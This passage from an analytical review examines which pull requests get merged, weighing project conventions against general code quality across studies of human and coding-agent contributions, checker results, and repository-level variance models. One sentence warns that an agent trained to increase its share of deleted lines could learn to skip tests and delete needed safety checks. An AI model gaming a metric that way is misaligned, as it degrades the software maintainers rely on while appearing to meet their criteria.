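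Some of the labels may also be wrong. Spring Boot accepted only 8% of its pull requests in these data and Netty 16%, which is suspiciously low for projects that depend on outside contributions. The researchers counted a pull request as accepted if GitHub marked it as merged or if a commit to the main branch closed it, and they acknowledge that this can miss changes that maintainers merged by hand. Zou and colleagues checked for such cases and found that 2,921 of the 11,923 pull requests that GitHub showed as unmerged, about a quarter, had been merged. If the same happened at Spring Boot and Netty, many of the changes labelled as rejected are in the released software. Such errors push any classifier's score towards 50%.

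Azeem, Shafiq and colleagues (2024), in *Code smells in pull requests*, got a less surprising result with a narrower measure. A code smell is a design choice that works but tends to cause trouble later, such as a method hundreds of lines long or a "god class" that does far too much. Among 21,000 pull requests from 25 popular Java projects, 37% of the accepted ones had code smells, compared with 44% of the rejected ones. This 7-percentage-point difference is in the same direction as the 12-point difference in Lenarduzzi and colleagues' table. It isn't clear that the smells themselves put the maintainers off, since pull requests with smells were also more complex. A complex change is more likely to contain a long method and also more likely to be rejected for other reasons.

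### Many general rules are somebody's conventions

Five rules account for two thirds of the violations that Lenarduzzi and colleagues counted. The most common, with over a million, is the Law of Demeter, which discourages reaching through one object to get at another, as in `order.getCustomer().getName()`. Two of the others want a comment in certain places and limit how long comments can be. The last two ask developers to mark method arguments and local variables as `final`, meaning that the code never assigns them a new value:

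```java
int readTimeout(Settings settings)         // PMD reports a violation
int readTimeout(final Settings settings)   // PMD is satisfied
```

Both lines do the same thing. Many Java projects leave out `final`, so PMD reports a violation for each new method that follows the local habit. Adding `final` avoids the violation but makes the code look slightly odd next to everything else. A language model of the project would rate the second line as more surprising, and Zou and colleagues' 37 criteria wouldn't distinguish between the two.

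So the supposedly absolute measure includes many conventions, often not the project's own. If maintainers judge by local fit, we would expect them to ignore most of these violations, so the near-zero result is not evidence that they ignore defects. PMD does have rules that flag code that is probably broken, but millions of reports about `final` and comments can obscure their effect. The researchers also analysed the rules by priority and found no difference, but their tables are inconsistent about the priorities. One table lists the Law of Demeter rule, which has a million violations, at level 4, while another lists fewer than 90,000 violations for all level 4 rules combined.

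Checkers also miss most of what reviewers mean by quality. PMD can't detect whether a bug fix fixes the bug, whether a feature is worth having or whether `distinct()` mishandles duplicates on PostgreSQL. Lenarduzzi and colleagues recognise that measuring quality by later defects or the presence of tests might have given different results. In a 2019 preprint, they concluded that "code quality" doesn't affect acceptance, but in the journal version they refer to quality flaws measured by PMD, a narrower claim that their data can address.

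Their manual check has a similar limit. They looked for mentions of quality issues in rejection messages, but reviewers tend to raise such issues earlier, in comments on the code. A contributor who gives up at that stage may leave a pull request that someone later closes without explanation.

### Fit and quality overlap in the relative measures too

A change can look unusual because it ignores the project's conventions or because it is bad code. In ten Java projects with about 7,000 bug-fixing commits in total, buggy code was harder for a language model to predict than other code, and it became easier to predict once developers had fixed it. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that rejected changes were less similar to the project, but this difference may partly reflect mistakes in the code.

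A second model would help to separate the two. Suppose that two rejected changes both score 5 bits per token under a model of the receiving project, where accepted changes average 3. A general model trained on thousands of other projects gives one of them 5 bits and the other 3:

| | Model of this project | General model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 5 bits | 5 bits | unusual anywhere |
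| Change B | 5 bits | 3 bits | ordinary elsewhere, unusual here |

Only Change B is good evidence of a local mismatch. Change A might contain a bug, or it might deal with a subject that is rare in every model's training data. Similarity to the receiving project isn't enough to distinguish the two changes.

The link between similarity and merging could also reflect the author's experience. Experienced contributors write code that looks like the project's, and they also know which changes the maintainers want, whom to ask and how to describe the work. This is less of a worry for formatting, because Zou and colleagues still found an effect of style after controlling for the contributor's earlier merges. However, a count of merges is only a rough measure of what someone knows about a project. The result also doesn't extend to the use of helpers or the choice of words in names, because the style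 score leaves out helpers and checks only how names are capitalised.

Repairs during review make both kinds of study harder to interpret. For example, a Java pull request might arrive with tabs and a missing check for an empty value, and the contributor might fix both before the merge, after the reviewer objects. A study of final versions will record that the maintainer accepted a clean, consistent change, while a study of first versions will record that the maintainer accepted a flawed, inconsistent one, which makes it look as though neither flaw mattered. Lenarduzzi and colleagues took the code from each pull request's branch, which normally holds the latest version. They also noticed that 11 of their 28 projects used Checkstyle, the checker that Zou and colleagues ran. Where such a checker runs automatically, contributors can fix violations before a maintainer looks at the code.

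With all this in mind, the two families of study are closer than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Compared with | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | the receiving project's code | rejected changes less similar | similarity also reflects bugs and experience |
| Zou and colleagues | the edited files | *f*² of 1.6% to 3.1% | style gets credit for size |
| Lenarduzzi and colleagues | PMD's rules | 55% of accepted and 67% of rejected had violations; AUC near 50% | many rules are conventions; doubtful labels |
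| Azeem and colleagues | definitions of code smells | 37% of accepted and 44% of rejected had smells | complex changes have more smells |

A phi of 0.12 corresponds to an *f*² of about 1.5%, which is in the same range as the style effect. The comparison is rough, because Zou and colleagues controlled for the project and other factors, while the phi comes from a raw table. Still, it gives no reason to think that formatting matters and defects don't. These studies show that neither formatting nor the flaws a checker can find explains much about which pull requests get merged.

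### Flaws that get through

If maintainers reliably filtered out poor code, merged changes would contain little of it. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) tested this in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, using 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that maintainers of 206 Python repositories had merged. They ran SonarQube, another rule checker, on the repository immediately before and after each merge and counted the new issues.

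At least one new issue appeared in 190 of the fixes, or 16%. Of the 1,190 issues, 1,059 were code smells. The three most common kinds were repeated text strings, overly complicated functions and unused parameters, which made up a little under half of the smells. SonarQube also reported 48 bugs and rated 41 of them at its highest severity. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function, which can crash a Python program when it reaches that line. The total depends heavily on a few large changes, and a single pull request by the agent Cursor added 233 of the issues, about a fifth.

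Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality. That is true of any single merge, but the study has no rejected pull requests for comparison, so it can't show that maintainers ignore quality. The rejected fixes might have been much worse. The study also has no human baseline, so the 16% doesn't show that agents are careless. SonarQube counts a repeated string as a code smell even if the project's maintainers accept it.

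Running the code is a more direct test than checking it against rules. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents and found that nine produced no significant speed-up or made the program slower. Nearly half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. In most cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer that anything had improved. Maintainers presumably did care about speed, since it was the purpose of these changes, but they had no easy way to see whether it had improved.

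A merge label can reflect only what the maintainer noticed. A maintainer can see tabs in the diff but may not notice a slowdown until somebody runs a benchmark. A model trained on merge labels could therefore learn to meet visible requirements, whether local or general, better than hidden ones.

The same study does suggest that general quality counts. Of the properties of the fixes themselves, only the share of deleted lines consistently predicted merging both within the same agent and within the same repository. Maintainers were more likely to merge small fixes that removed code than fixes that added large mechanisms, and avoiding needless code is good in nearly any project. But the agent's track record and the earlier merge rate both improved the predictions more than any group of content measures did.

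### Is consistency worth anything in itself?

If consistent code is easier to read and change, then matching the surrounding code is also a transferable quality, although the discussion so far has separated local fit from quality. A maintainer who rejects a lone `readFile` would then be protecting the software, not just a preference.

Zou and colleagues leave open whether consistency itself helps. They cite earlier work that links indentation to how well people understand a program, poor names to lower code quality, and breaches of coding standards to faults. Those findings concern particular habits, some of which may be better in any project. To show that consistency itself helps, a study would have to compare codebases that follow different conventions equally strictly with codebases that mix them, and measure how many bugs appear or how long changes take.

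Maintainers' reactions to clean-up patches suggest what they value, though not whether they are right. Among the pull requests that Lenarduzzi and colleagues read by hand, 36 were meant only to fix problems that a checker had reported. Maintainers accepted 16 and rejected 20, often replying that the fixes were unnecessary or cosmetic. In five of the rejected cases, they later fixed the problems themselves in one combined change. By contrast, maintainers merged 14 of the 18 renaming patches from Allamanis and colleagues, which followed each project's own code.

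The samples are small, and the renaming patches contained only high-confidence suggestions. Yet both sets of patches tidied code without adding new behaviour, and maintainers were more willing to accept the patches that followed their own project's standard.

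## How much outcomes differ between repositories

Another way to look for local influence is to test how well a repository's identity alone predicts whether a pull request is merged. Identity predicts this well if some repositories merge nearly every pull request and others hardly any, but repositories with different merge rates may still have the same standards.

### The multilevel model

A multilevel model divides the variation in an outcome into a part between groups and a part inside them. For merge decisions the groups are repositories, and the model is

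$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \mathbf{x}_{ij}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$$

Here *p* is the probability that repository *j* merges pull request *i*. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. The vector **x** contains measured features, such as the size of the change, and *u*ⱼ is the repository's offset: how much more or less readily it merges than those features predict. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the remaining variance that lies between repositories:

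$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the outcome is a yes or a no, statisticians define the variance within repositories, σ², by assuming that each decision depends on a continuous score and that a merge happens when the score passes a threshold. They set σ² to π²/3 ≈ 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution that the model uses.

Suppose two repositories receive equally many pull requests, and one merges 90% of them and the other 50%. Their log-odds are 2.20 and 0, so each lies 1.10 from the midpoint, and τ² is 1.10² = 1.21. The ICC is 1.21/(1.21 + 3.29) = 0.27. Even with such different merge rates, almost three quarters of the variance is between pull requests in the same repository.

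### Intercepts and slopes

The offset *u*ⱼ raises or lowers a repository's chance of merging anything at all. To describe what a repository rewards, the model needs a second offset, *v*ⱼ, on the effect of a feature *x*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = (\beta_0 + u_j) + (\beta_1 + v_j)\,x_{ij}$$

The first bracket is the repository's intercept and the second is its slope. In these invented examples, half of each project's pull requests have the feature in question:

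| Feature | Project | Merged without it | Merged with it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes tests | Lenient project | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Includes tests | Strict project | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Uses a shared helper | Alder | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Uses a shared helper | Birch | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The lenient and strict projects have the same standard. Tests multiply the odds of a merge by six in both, from 1.5 to 9 in the lenient project and from 0.25 to 1.5 in the strict one. Only their intercepts differ, which is enough to produce a positive ICC. Alder and Birch have opposite standards, but a model in which only the intercepts vary gives an ICC of zero because both projects merge the same share of pull requests.

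Differing slopes are the evidence that projects have different standards, but whether slopes differ depends heavily on how a researcher measures the feature. Using underscores in names would help a contribution in one project and hurt it in another, while matching the naming style of the file could help equally in both, since they apply the same conditional rule. Zou and colleagues' study of Java style used the second kind of measure, with a separate baseline for each project and one shared slope for inconsistency.

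Conventions can also affect the intercept. If a project has an unusual rule that most outsiders break, and its maintainers close those pull requests, its merge rate falls. So the ICC is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much conventions matter, because it can be large even when every project has the same standards and zero even when they have opposite ones.

### Agent and human pull requests in the same repositories

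Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated ICCs for pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars. To find out whether the repository matters more for agents than for people, Russo also collected human pull requests from the same repositories and months. The matched sample contains 10,623 agent and 36,102 human pull requests from 280 repositories. Each repository has at least ten resolved pull requests of each kind and contributes no more than 200 of either. The human pull requests are those left after Russo removed bots and identifiable agents, so agents probably wrote some of their code.

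Russo modelled the two groups separately and, in both models, controlled for the size of the change and the repository's stars, forks, main language, number of agent pull requests, codebase size and age.

| Outcome | ICC, agent | ICC, human | Gap (95% interval) | Ratio of between-repository variances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) | 2.39 (1.71 to 3.47) |
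| Changes requested | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.20) | 1.66 (1.11 to 2.28) |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded intraclass correlations (ICCs). The between-repository variance in rejection was 1.22 for agent pull requests, almost the same as in the example of two repositories that merge 90% and 50% of pull requests. For human pull requests it was 0.51, which corresponds to merge rates of 86% and 60% around the same midpoint.

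The agent records stopped in July 2025, but Russo looked up the human outcomes in June 2026, so maintainers had almost a year longer to decide on human pull requests. To correct for this, Russo counted any human pull request resolved after the agent records ended as still open. The correction changed the results on waiting times considerably but hardly affected those on rejection, where the variance ratio without it was 2.36.

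Requested changes have high ICCs. Much of this variation may come from whether a repository reviews pull requests, rather than from the local standards its reviewers enforce, such as using `setting_or_default`. A reviewer can only request changes in a formal review, and in the wider dataset only 24% of agent pull requests received one. Whether a pull request attracted any review or comment had an ICC of 0.77 for agents and 0.67 for humans.

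### What the measured differences leave unexplained

Russo tested how much of the difference between repositories had an obvious explanation, using a larger sample of agent pull requests from 404 repositories. The model controlled for the change's size, date and type of task, the agent that made it, and the repository's popularity, language and activity. These factors explained between 27% and 45% of the between-repository variance, depending on the outcome, but the ICC for rejection was still 0.26. Codebase size and age explained about 9% of the remaining between-repository variance for rejection and less than 1% for requested changes.

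In the matched repositories, Russo tested explanations specific to agents. One was a written policy on AI contributions, but only 7 of 316 repositories had one in force when an agent pull request arrived, too few to explain much. Another was a context file such as `AGENTS.md`, which contains a project's instructions for coding agents. More than half of the repositories had such a file, but having one explained 0.1% of the variance in rejection and none of the variance in requested changes.

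Context files are a natural place to write down project conventions, but Russo recorded only whether a file existed. Two repositories can both have an `AGENTS.md`, with opposite instructions about error handling. The comparison therefore tests whether having a file shifts a repository's merge rate (its intercept), and it can't show that conventions don't matter.

The role of the person who launched the agent was the most useful explanation, accounting for 10% of the between-repository variance in rejection. This may be an underestimate, because the records did not identify the launcher for one in five agent pull requests. Nearly all of those were by Devin.

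None of the variables measured how well a change fitted the project. The unexplained variance could partly reflect conventions, but Russo concludes that it has no identified source, so attributing it to convention would be a guess.

Russo found a further problem with the comparison between agents and humans by running a placebo test. A contributor sets the initial size of a pull request before any maintainer sees it, so the repository's review process shouldn't affect that size. Yet initial size also depended more on the repository for agents than for humans. The ICC gap was 0.10 for changed lines (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15) and 0.09 for changed files (0.03 to 0.13).

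So agent pull requests differ more between repositories even before review. For example, one team may use agents for typing corrections and another for whole features. Russo controlled for size, which removes its direct effect on rejection but not the effects of the other differences between a correction and a feature. Part of the 0.14 gap in rejection therefore comes from differences in what people ask agents to do, although the test doesn't show how much.

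Some repositories may also look stricter because the agent they use does worse work. Most repositories in the larger sample received pull requests from only one of the five agents, and the matched models did not control for which agent it was.

### 3.3 million pull requests

In *Pull Request Decisions Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined many more projects than Russo did. They searched the literature for every factor linked to merge decisions and collected data on 3,347,937 closed pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects. Their main model contains 46 factors and gives each project its own intercept.

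A handful of factors did most of the work:

| Factor | Share of the variance explained by all 46 |
|---|---|
| Whether the submitter also closed or merged the pull request | 31% |
| How long it stayed open | 21% |
| How many reviews the person deciding had done in the project | 14% |
| Whether it had comments | 12% |
| Whether the submitter was a core member | 5% |

Measured characteristics of the project, such as its age, size and number of open pull requests, contributed about 1% of the variation explained by the measured factors. That total excludes the project's own intercept, which first absorbs any stable difference between projects, whatever its cause. The 1% therefore doesn't show that the project hardly matters, only that age, size and similar characteristics explain little about a decision once the model accounts for which project made it.

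The two contributions are easier to compare in Zou and colleagues' smaller study of 117 Java projects. The measured factors alone explained 16.8% of the variance in merging, and adding the project term raised this to 31.2%. The project therefore accounted for (31.2 − 16.8)/(100 − 16.8), or about 17%, of the variance that the measured factors left unexplained. This is close to Russo's 13% for human rejections, even though the two studies used different projects, years and controls.

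The same effect explains an odd coefficient in *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper. Raising a project's acceptance rate by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of the next merge by 0.98, which is almost no change. Past acceptance normally predicts future acceptance well, but a model that gives each project its own intercept already accounts for this.

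Zhang and colleagues did not give each project its own slopes. They did refit the model to different groups of pull requests, which is a coarse way to see whether slopes change. These are the odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor, by the number of active core developers:

| Factor | Up to 4 | 5 to 10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter is a core member | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
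| Number of commits | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Has comments | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The effects are somewhat weaker in larger teams but never change direction. They differed much more depending on who closed the pull request. The decider's reviewing experience multiplied the odds of a merge by 2.86 when people decided on their own pull requests and by 0.98 when they decided on someone else's. Most people with no reviewing experience in a project cannot merge there, so they can only close their own pull requests by withdrawing them.

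Neither comparison provides much evidence about code standards. Grouping by team size combines thousands of projects whose conventions may have nothing in common, and the strongest factors describe people and process. Two of the top five, how long a pull request stayed open and whether it had comments, aren't known when it is submitted and partly result from the review whose outcome they help predict.

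### The weight of a repository's history

*Merged, Not Measured*, the study of agents' performance fixes, contains more information about the code. Its researchers identified 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 repositories and classified the inefficiency, the solution and the tests in each. Maintainers had closed 1,105 of them and merged 57% of those. The researchers then fitted a series of nested models, each of which keeps the previous model's variables and adds a new group:

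| Variables added | Pseudo-*R*² |
|---|---|
| Controls: type of inefficiency, attached measurement, tests, size, outside review, popularity and others | 0.053 |
| The agent and the style of its description | 0.119 |
| The shape of the diff, including the share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| New files, shared abstractions and other added machinery | 0.145 |
| The repository's history with agent pull requests | 0.232 |

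Pseudo-*R*² measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every fix the same chance of being merged. Unlike an ICC, it isn't a share of variance, so the two can't be compared directly.

The history group improved the fit most, even though it was added last and could explain only the variation that the other variables had left unexplained. Its main variable was the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository had merged, counting only decisions made before the new fix arrived. Each additional ten percentage points multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.3. A fix with a 50% chance in a repository that had merged 40% of its earlier agent pull requests would have about a 79% chance in an otherwise similar repository that had merged 90%.

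This earlier merge rate estimates the repository's intercept. It predicts well but doesn't explain why the rate was high or low. The maintainers might be strict about conventions, have received poor submissions, or not want agents' work at all. The history group also includes GitHub's record of the submitter's relationship to the repository, which reflects permissions and familiarity more than code.

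Each ten-point increase in the share of deleted lines also multiplied the odds by roughly 1.3. The effect of a fix's characteristics was therefore not negligible compared with that of the repository. Repository history may contribute more to the model's overall fit simply because merge rates vary widely, from repositories that reject nearly all agent pull requests to ones that merge nearly all.

### Comparing fixes inside 74 repositories

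The researchers compared merged and rejected fixes within each of the 74 repositories that had both, to remove the effect of differences in how strict repositories are overall. A feature linked to merging only because it is more common in fixes sent to lenient repositories should show no difference in this comparison.

The style of a fix's description had no visible effect of its own on whether maintainers merged the fix. Across all repositories, rejected fixes had much longer descriptions than merged ones, with a median of 271 words against 97, and more headings, bullet points and emoji. These differences reflected which agent wrote the fix. Codex typically wrote about 40 words, and maintainers merged 73% of its fixes, while Copilot and Devin usually wrote between 250 and 400 words and had merge rates of 50% and 30%. For each of these agents, merged and rejected descriptions were about equally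 long, and the typical difference within the 74 repositories was zero.

The share of deleted lines did survive. The researchers define it as

$$d = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}}}{L_{\text{added}} + L_{\text{deleted}}}$$

A fix that rewrites existing lines scores near 0.5, and one that only adds code scores 0. The typical score was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. Merged fixes also scored higher for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, and in 50 of the 74 repositories. Rejected fixes scored higher in 23 repositories.

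Two fixes by Codex show the range of outcomes. One replaced newly created random-number generators with a shared one in 16 files, adding 32 lines and deleting 30, and Codex's operator merged it after eight minutes. The other set up caching for an online shop, adding 48 lines, including a new file, and deleting 9. The owner closed it four days later without comment.

The closed fixes came from 502 repositories, but most of these received only one fix or had maintainers who made the same decision every time. A within-repository comparison has to omit those repositories, so its results apply to the remaining 74, where maintainers accepted some of the agents' performance fixes but not others.

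### Is deleting code a transferable quality?

The surviving feature may be a transferable quality because maintainers everywhere dislike needless code, and its appearance across three agents and dozens of repositories supports this interpretation. It may also reflect local fit, because comparing fixes within one repository controls only for the repository's general strictness, not for how well each fix follows the project's conventions.

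A rejected fix to GitButler, a version-control program, shows how project-specific conventions and general code quality can overlap. The program's branch display kept looking up the user's name and email address. Copilot wrote a service to cache them for 30 seconds, adding 175 lines of production code and deleting 13. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes and explained that "the query system has caching built in". Like a request to reuse an existing helper, this objection is partly general and partly local, since the code was unnecessary only because the project already had caching.

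By contrast, when Devin added caching to assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, it wrapped five existing calls in React's standard caching function. Deletions made up 45 of the change's 101 lines, and the project merged it within 19 minutes. Reusing what is already available tends to involve changing existing lines rather than adding new ones. The share of deleted lines can therefore reflect knowledge of the repository as well as general restraint.

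The share is also only a rough sign of either, because adding a thorough test lowers it and deleting a necessary safety check raises it. An agent trained to increase the share could learn to skip thorough tests and delete necessary checks.

*Merged, Not Measured* compares a language model's choices with actual merge decisions in 40 pairs of fixes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The researchers gave Claude Opus the titles, descriptions, file lists and diff excerpts in random order, without the outcomes, and asked which fix it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. Choosing the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have been right in 24.

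The model could not explore the repository, so its success suggests that a general reader could see much of what separated the fixes. It more often described the rejected fix as adding machinery, and it found the merged fix easier to read in 31 of the 40 pairs. This is some of the better evidence for transferable quality, but the sample is small, the diff excerpts include some of the surrounding code, and the model may have seen some of these public pull requests during training. The researchers treat the result as evidence that a careful reader could see the difference, not that the maintainers read that carefully.

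### Signs of differing slopes

None of these studies estimated a separate slope for each repository. That would require many merged and rejected changes from each repository, all measured on the same features, and few repositories have enough. But two results on performance fixes suggest that slopes vary between groups of repositories.

The first concerns the share of deleted lines. In repositories that had previously merged between 40% and 91% of agent pull requests, going from no deletions to only deletions multiplied the odds of a merge by 8.6. In repositories that had merged 40% or less, the estimate was only 1.5 to 2.1 and could easily have been due to chance. The second group had only 165 fixes, and a clear result in a large group and an unclear one in a small group don't establish that the two groups differ. If they do differ, perhaps maintainers who don't want agents' work pay little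 attention to what is in it.

The second result compares types of project. The researchers separated fixes confined to one place from those that changed several files for a single mechanism, which they call architectural:

| Type of project | Local fixes merged | Architectural fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Content, library and server-client | 67% | 70% |
| Language implementations, big data and build tools | 56% | 37% |

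An architectural fix had slightly better odds of being merged than a local one in the first group and less than half the odds in the second. The contrast also appeared within Codex and Copilot separately, so it doesn't only reflect which agents worked in which repositories. This is the closest these studies come to showing that what gets a change merged differs between projects.

This difference does not yet show that conventions affect merge decisions. The researchers grouped the categories after seeing that the first three had high merge rates and the last three low ones, which makes a chance pattern more likely. A change across several files may also be riskier in a compiler than in a website. In that case, both groups of maintainers could be applying the same general standard of avoiding risky changes.

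### What else lies between repositories

Self-merging is probably one of the most common reasons for a high merge rate. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through their operator's account. The operator also merged 81% of the merged performance fixes from Codex, 95% of those from Cursor and 84% of those from Claude Code. Of 306 such self-merges, 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of these quick merges had no human comment.

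The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged one of these fixes after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation so that zooming would not repeat it, but the code checked a saved value that it never set, so it repeated the calculation every time for decoded audio. The merge label shows that the owner was satisfied, but nobody else had judged the fix. A repository with many such merges will look lenient whatever its conventions are.

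The first factor in the table from Zhang and colleagues is broader than self-merging because it also includes people closing their own pull requests. In their data, submitters decided 44% of pull requests themselves, and these were merged less often than those other people decided. Among pull requests without comments, for instance, the merge rates were 88% and 93%. A pull request gets the same "closed unmerged" label whether a contributor spots a mistake and withdraws it or a maintainer refuses it.

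Staffing affects outcomes because a pull request can fail when nobody looks at it. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days of inactivity, and 37 of its 101 rejected performance fixes ended this way, 26 of them without any human comment. One of Devin's pull requests changed how the scheduling program Cal.com loads its availability page. No person replied, and it closed one second after Devin posted its inactivity notice. Such a fix will close without review if a repository's maintainers take ten days to answer, but not if they take two, even if they would have liked the code in both cases.

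Some repositories are strict, either with everyone or with agents and strangers. Maintainers merged 3 of 48 performance fixes whose authors had no established relationship with the repository, according to GitHub's records. For an agent's bot account, having no such relationship means that the repository has never merged its work before. A general refusal to accept agents' contributions is a local rule in a sense, but an agent can't learn from it how to name a parameter or where to handle an error.

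Merges that maintainers make by hand outside GitHub can also raise the ICC, because the repositories that rely on them look stricter than they are.

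## What reviewers say and how maintainers judge blind

Merge records show which changes a project accepted but seldom why. Maintainers give their reasons in surveys and review comments. Researchers can also ask them to judge patches without telling them who wrote the code.

### Maintainers' own criteria

In *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (2015), Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues surveyed 749 people who merge pull requests on GitHub. They emailed one leading maintainer from each repository in their database that had received at least one pull request every week in 2013. About a third of respondents had heard of the survey elsewhere.

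Respondents to an open question about how they judge the quality of a contribution most often named conformity with style, ahead of test coverage and code quality. The researchers grouped the answers by hand, and the style group was broad. One respondent wanted code that "matches the project's current style", while another meant using the project's internal interfaces as intended. Many meant the conventions of the programming language, such as PEP 8 for Python, which a contributor can learn without seeing the project.

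Survey respondents chose the three most common reasons for rejection from a list. Of these respondents, 85% chose technical quality, 55% chose failing tests, and 48% chose failure to follow the project's conventions, which the list described as a matter of style. These are percentages of respondents, so they don't measure how many rejections each reason caused. A maintainer who rejected 80 pull requests for bad code, 15 for failing tests and 5 for style would choose all three reasons, and each would count equally.

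Maintainers' accounts of their decisions also differ from the records. Respondents gave little weight to a contributor's track record, but in Zou and colleagues' model of Java projects, track record mattered about three times as much as style. Gousios and colleagues recognise that respondents may want to appear fair or logical. Both findings could still be true, because people whose earlier work a project merged tend to write code that its maintainers like, so a maintainer who looked only at the code would also favour them.

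The survey suggests why maintainers could care so much about style yet reject few changes because of it. Almost half of the respondents said they were often or always pedantic about the style of code and documentation. But a maintainer who dislikes the style of a useful change can postpone the decision until the contributor fixes it.

### Comments about conventions

Review comments record what maintainers objected to at the time, so they are better evidence than maintainers' general recollections. Allamanis and colleagues drew Microsoft code reviews at random from the company's product groups and found feedback about conventions in 38% of them (95% interval 31% to 46%), which they summarise as roughly one third. Naming came up in 24% of the reviews and formatting in 9%.

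Only 18% of discussion threads, about 197 of 1,093, were about conventions, so conventions took up less of the discussion than the one-third figure suggests. These threads were concentrated in a minority of changes, about 64 reviews, with an average of about three threads each.

The study did not record whether anyone abandoned a change because of these comments. At Microsoft, a reviewer either signed off or waited for the author to respond, so an author who received a comment about naming normally changed the name.

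*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on pull requests written by AI agents into 12 themes. Style made up 10.6% of the comments on accepted pull requests and 8.9% of those on rejected ones. Comments about documentation were also more common on accepted pull requests, while comments about testing were more common on rejected ones.

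Reviewers probably save complaints about style for changes they expect to merge, since there is little point in correcting the names in a feature nobody wants. The complaints themselves therefore need not improve a contribution's chances. The difference is also small, and the model agreed with a human annotator on only 79% of the comments in a test sample. The model split local conventions across several categories. Words such as "helper" and "utility" indicated core implementation, and "changelog" indicated documentation, so a request to use `setting_or_default` might not have counted as style.

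Reviewers make some corrections without commenting. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions in 28 and added their own commits in another 28. These interventions often concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the repository's conventions, and seldom the code's main function. All 56 pull requests have a positive merge label, even though the agent's first version was not acceptable as submitted.

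### Reasons for rejecting agents' work

If most style objections lead to a revision, rejections should show which ones don't. Several research groups have read samples of rejected agent pull requests and assigned each a main reason for rejection.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, two annotators coded each of 353 rejections. They classed 35.7% as clear agent failures, 31.2% as workflow problems such as inactivity or a duplicate, and 33.1% as unexplained. None of these groups is specific to violations of project conventions. A rejection for breaking a project rule that an automated check enforces would look like an agent failure, and a rejection over an unstated objection to the design would look unexplained.

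Other studies use finer categories. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, sampled 109 rejections from each of five agents and another 109 from human contributors. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, drew 600 from the same five agents. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, concentrated on bug fixes, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) on security. The table gives the categories closest to conventions or design:

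| Study | Rejections | Closest categories | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 219, agents | style or formatting 3.7%, non-optimal design 5.9% | 38.8% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545, agents | non-optimal design 0.9% | 69.0% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 109, humans | non-optimal design 5.5% | 62.4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306, agents | wrong approach 2.6% | 49.3% |
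| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, agents | wrong branch or licence problem 1% | 38% |

Only the security study has a category for style, which its researchers added because the list they borrowed from earlier work had none. The design categories cover both general and project-specific problems. "Non-optimal design" includes solutions that would be inefficient anywhere as well as ones that clash with the project's architecture. "Wrong approach" means that the project solved the problem in another way, as when one maintainer said they "went a different way".

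Maintainers visibly reject few agent pull requests for breaking a convention. The true share may be higher, partly because most of these studies allow only one reason for each rejection. If a patch fails a test and also ignores an existing helper, the study is likely to record only the test failure. Ehsani and colleagues attribute 17% of rejections to failed builds or tests, but projects often check formatting rules in the same automated runs, so some of those rejections may be for formatting.

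### What silent rejections could hide

The unexplained rejections leave much more room for error. If *k* is the share of rejections with a stated objection to style or design, *u* the share with no stated reason, and *q* the unknown fraction of those silent cases that had the same cause, the true share is

$$k + uq$$

In the security study, *k* is 9.6% and *u* is 38.8%. The share of rejections about style or design is 9.6% if none of the silent rejections were, about 16% if they had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, and 48% if all of them were. For the agents in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, the same three assumptions give 0.9%, 3% and 70%. These ranges are too wide to establish how often conventions lead to rejection.

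Silence isn't random, so the middle assumption, though natural, may not hold. A failing test leaves a record even when nobody comments, but an objection to a name or a design leaves one only if someone writes it down, so silent cases may include more than their share of such objections. But many silent cases are not refusals by a maintainer. Nakashima and colleagues noticed contributors who opened a pull request and closed it themselves on the same day, without discussion.

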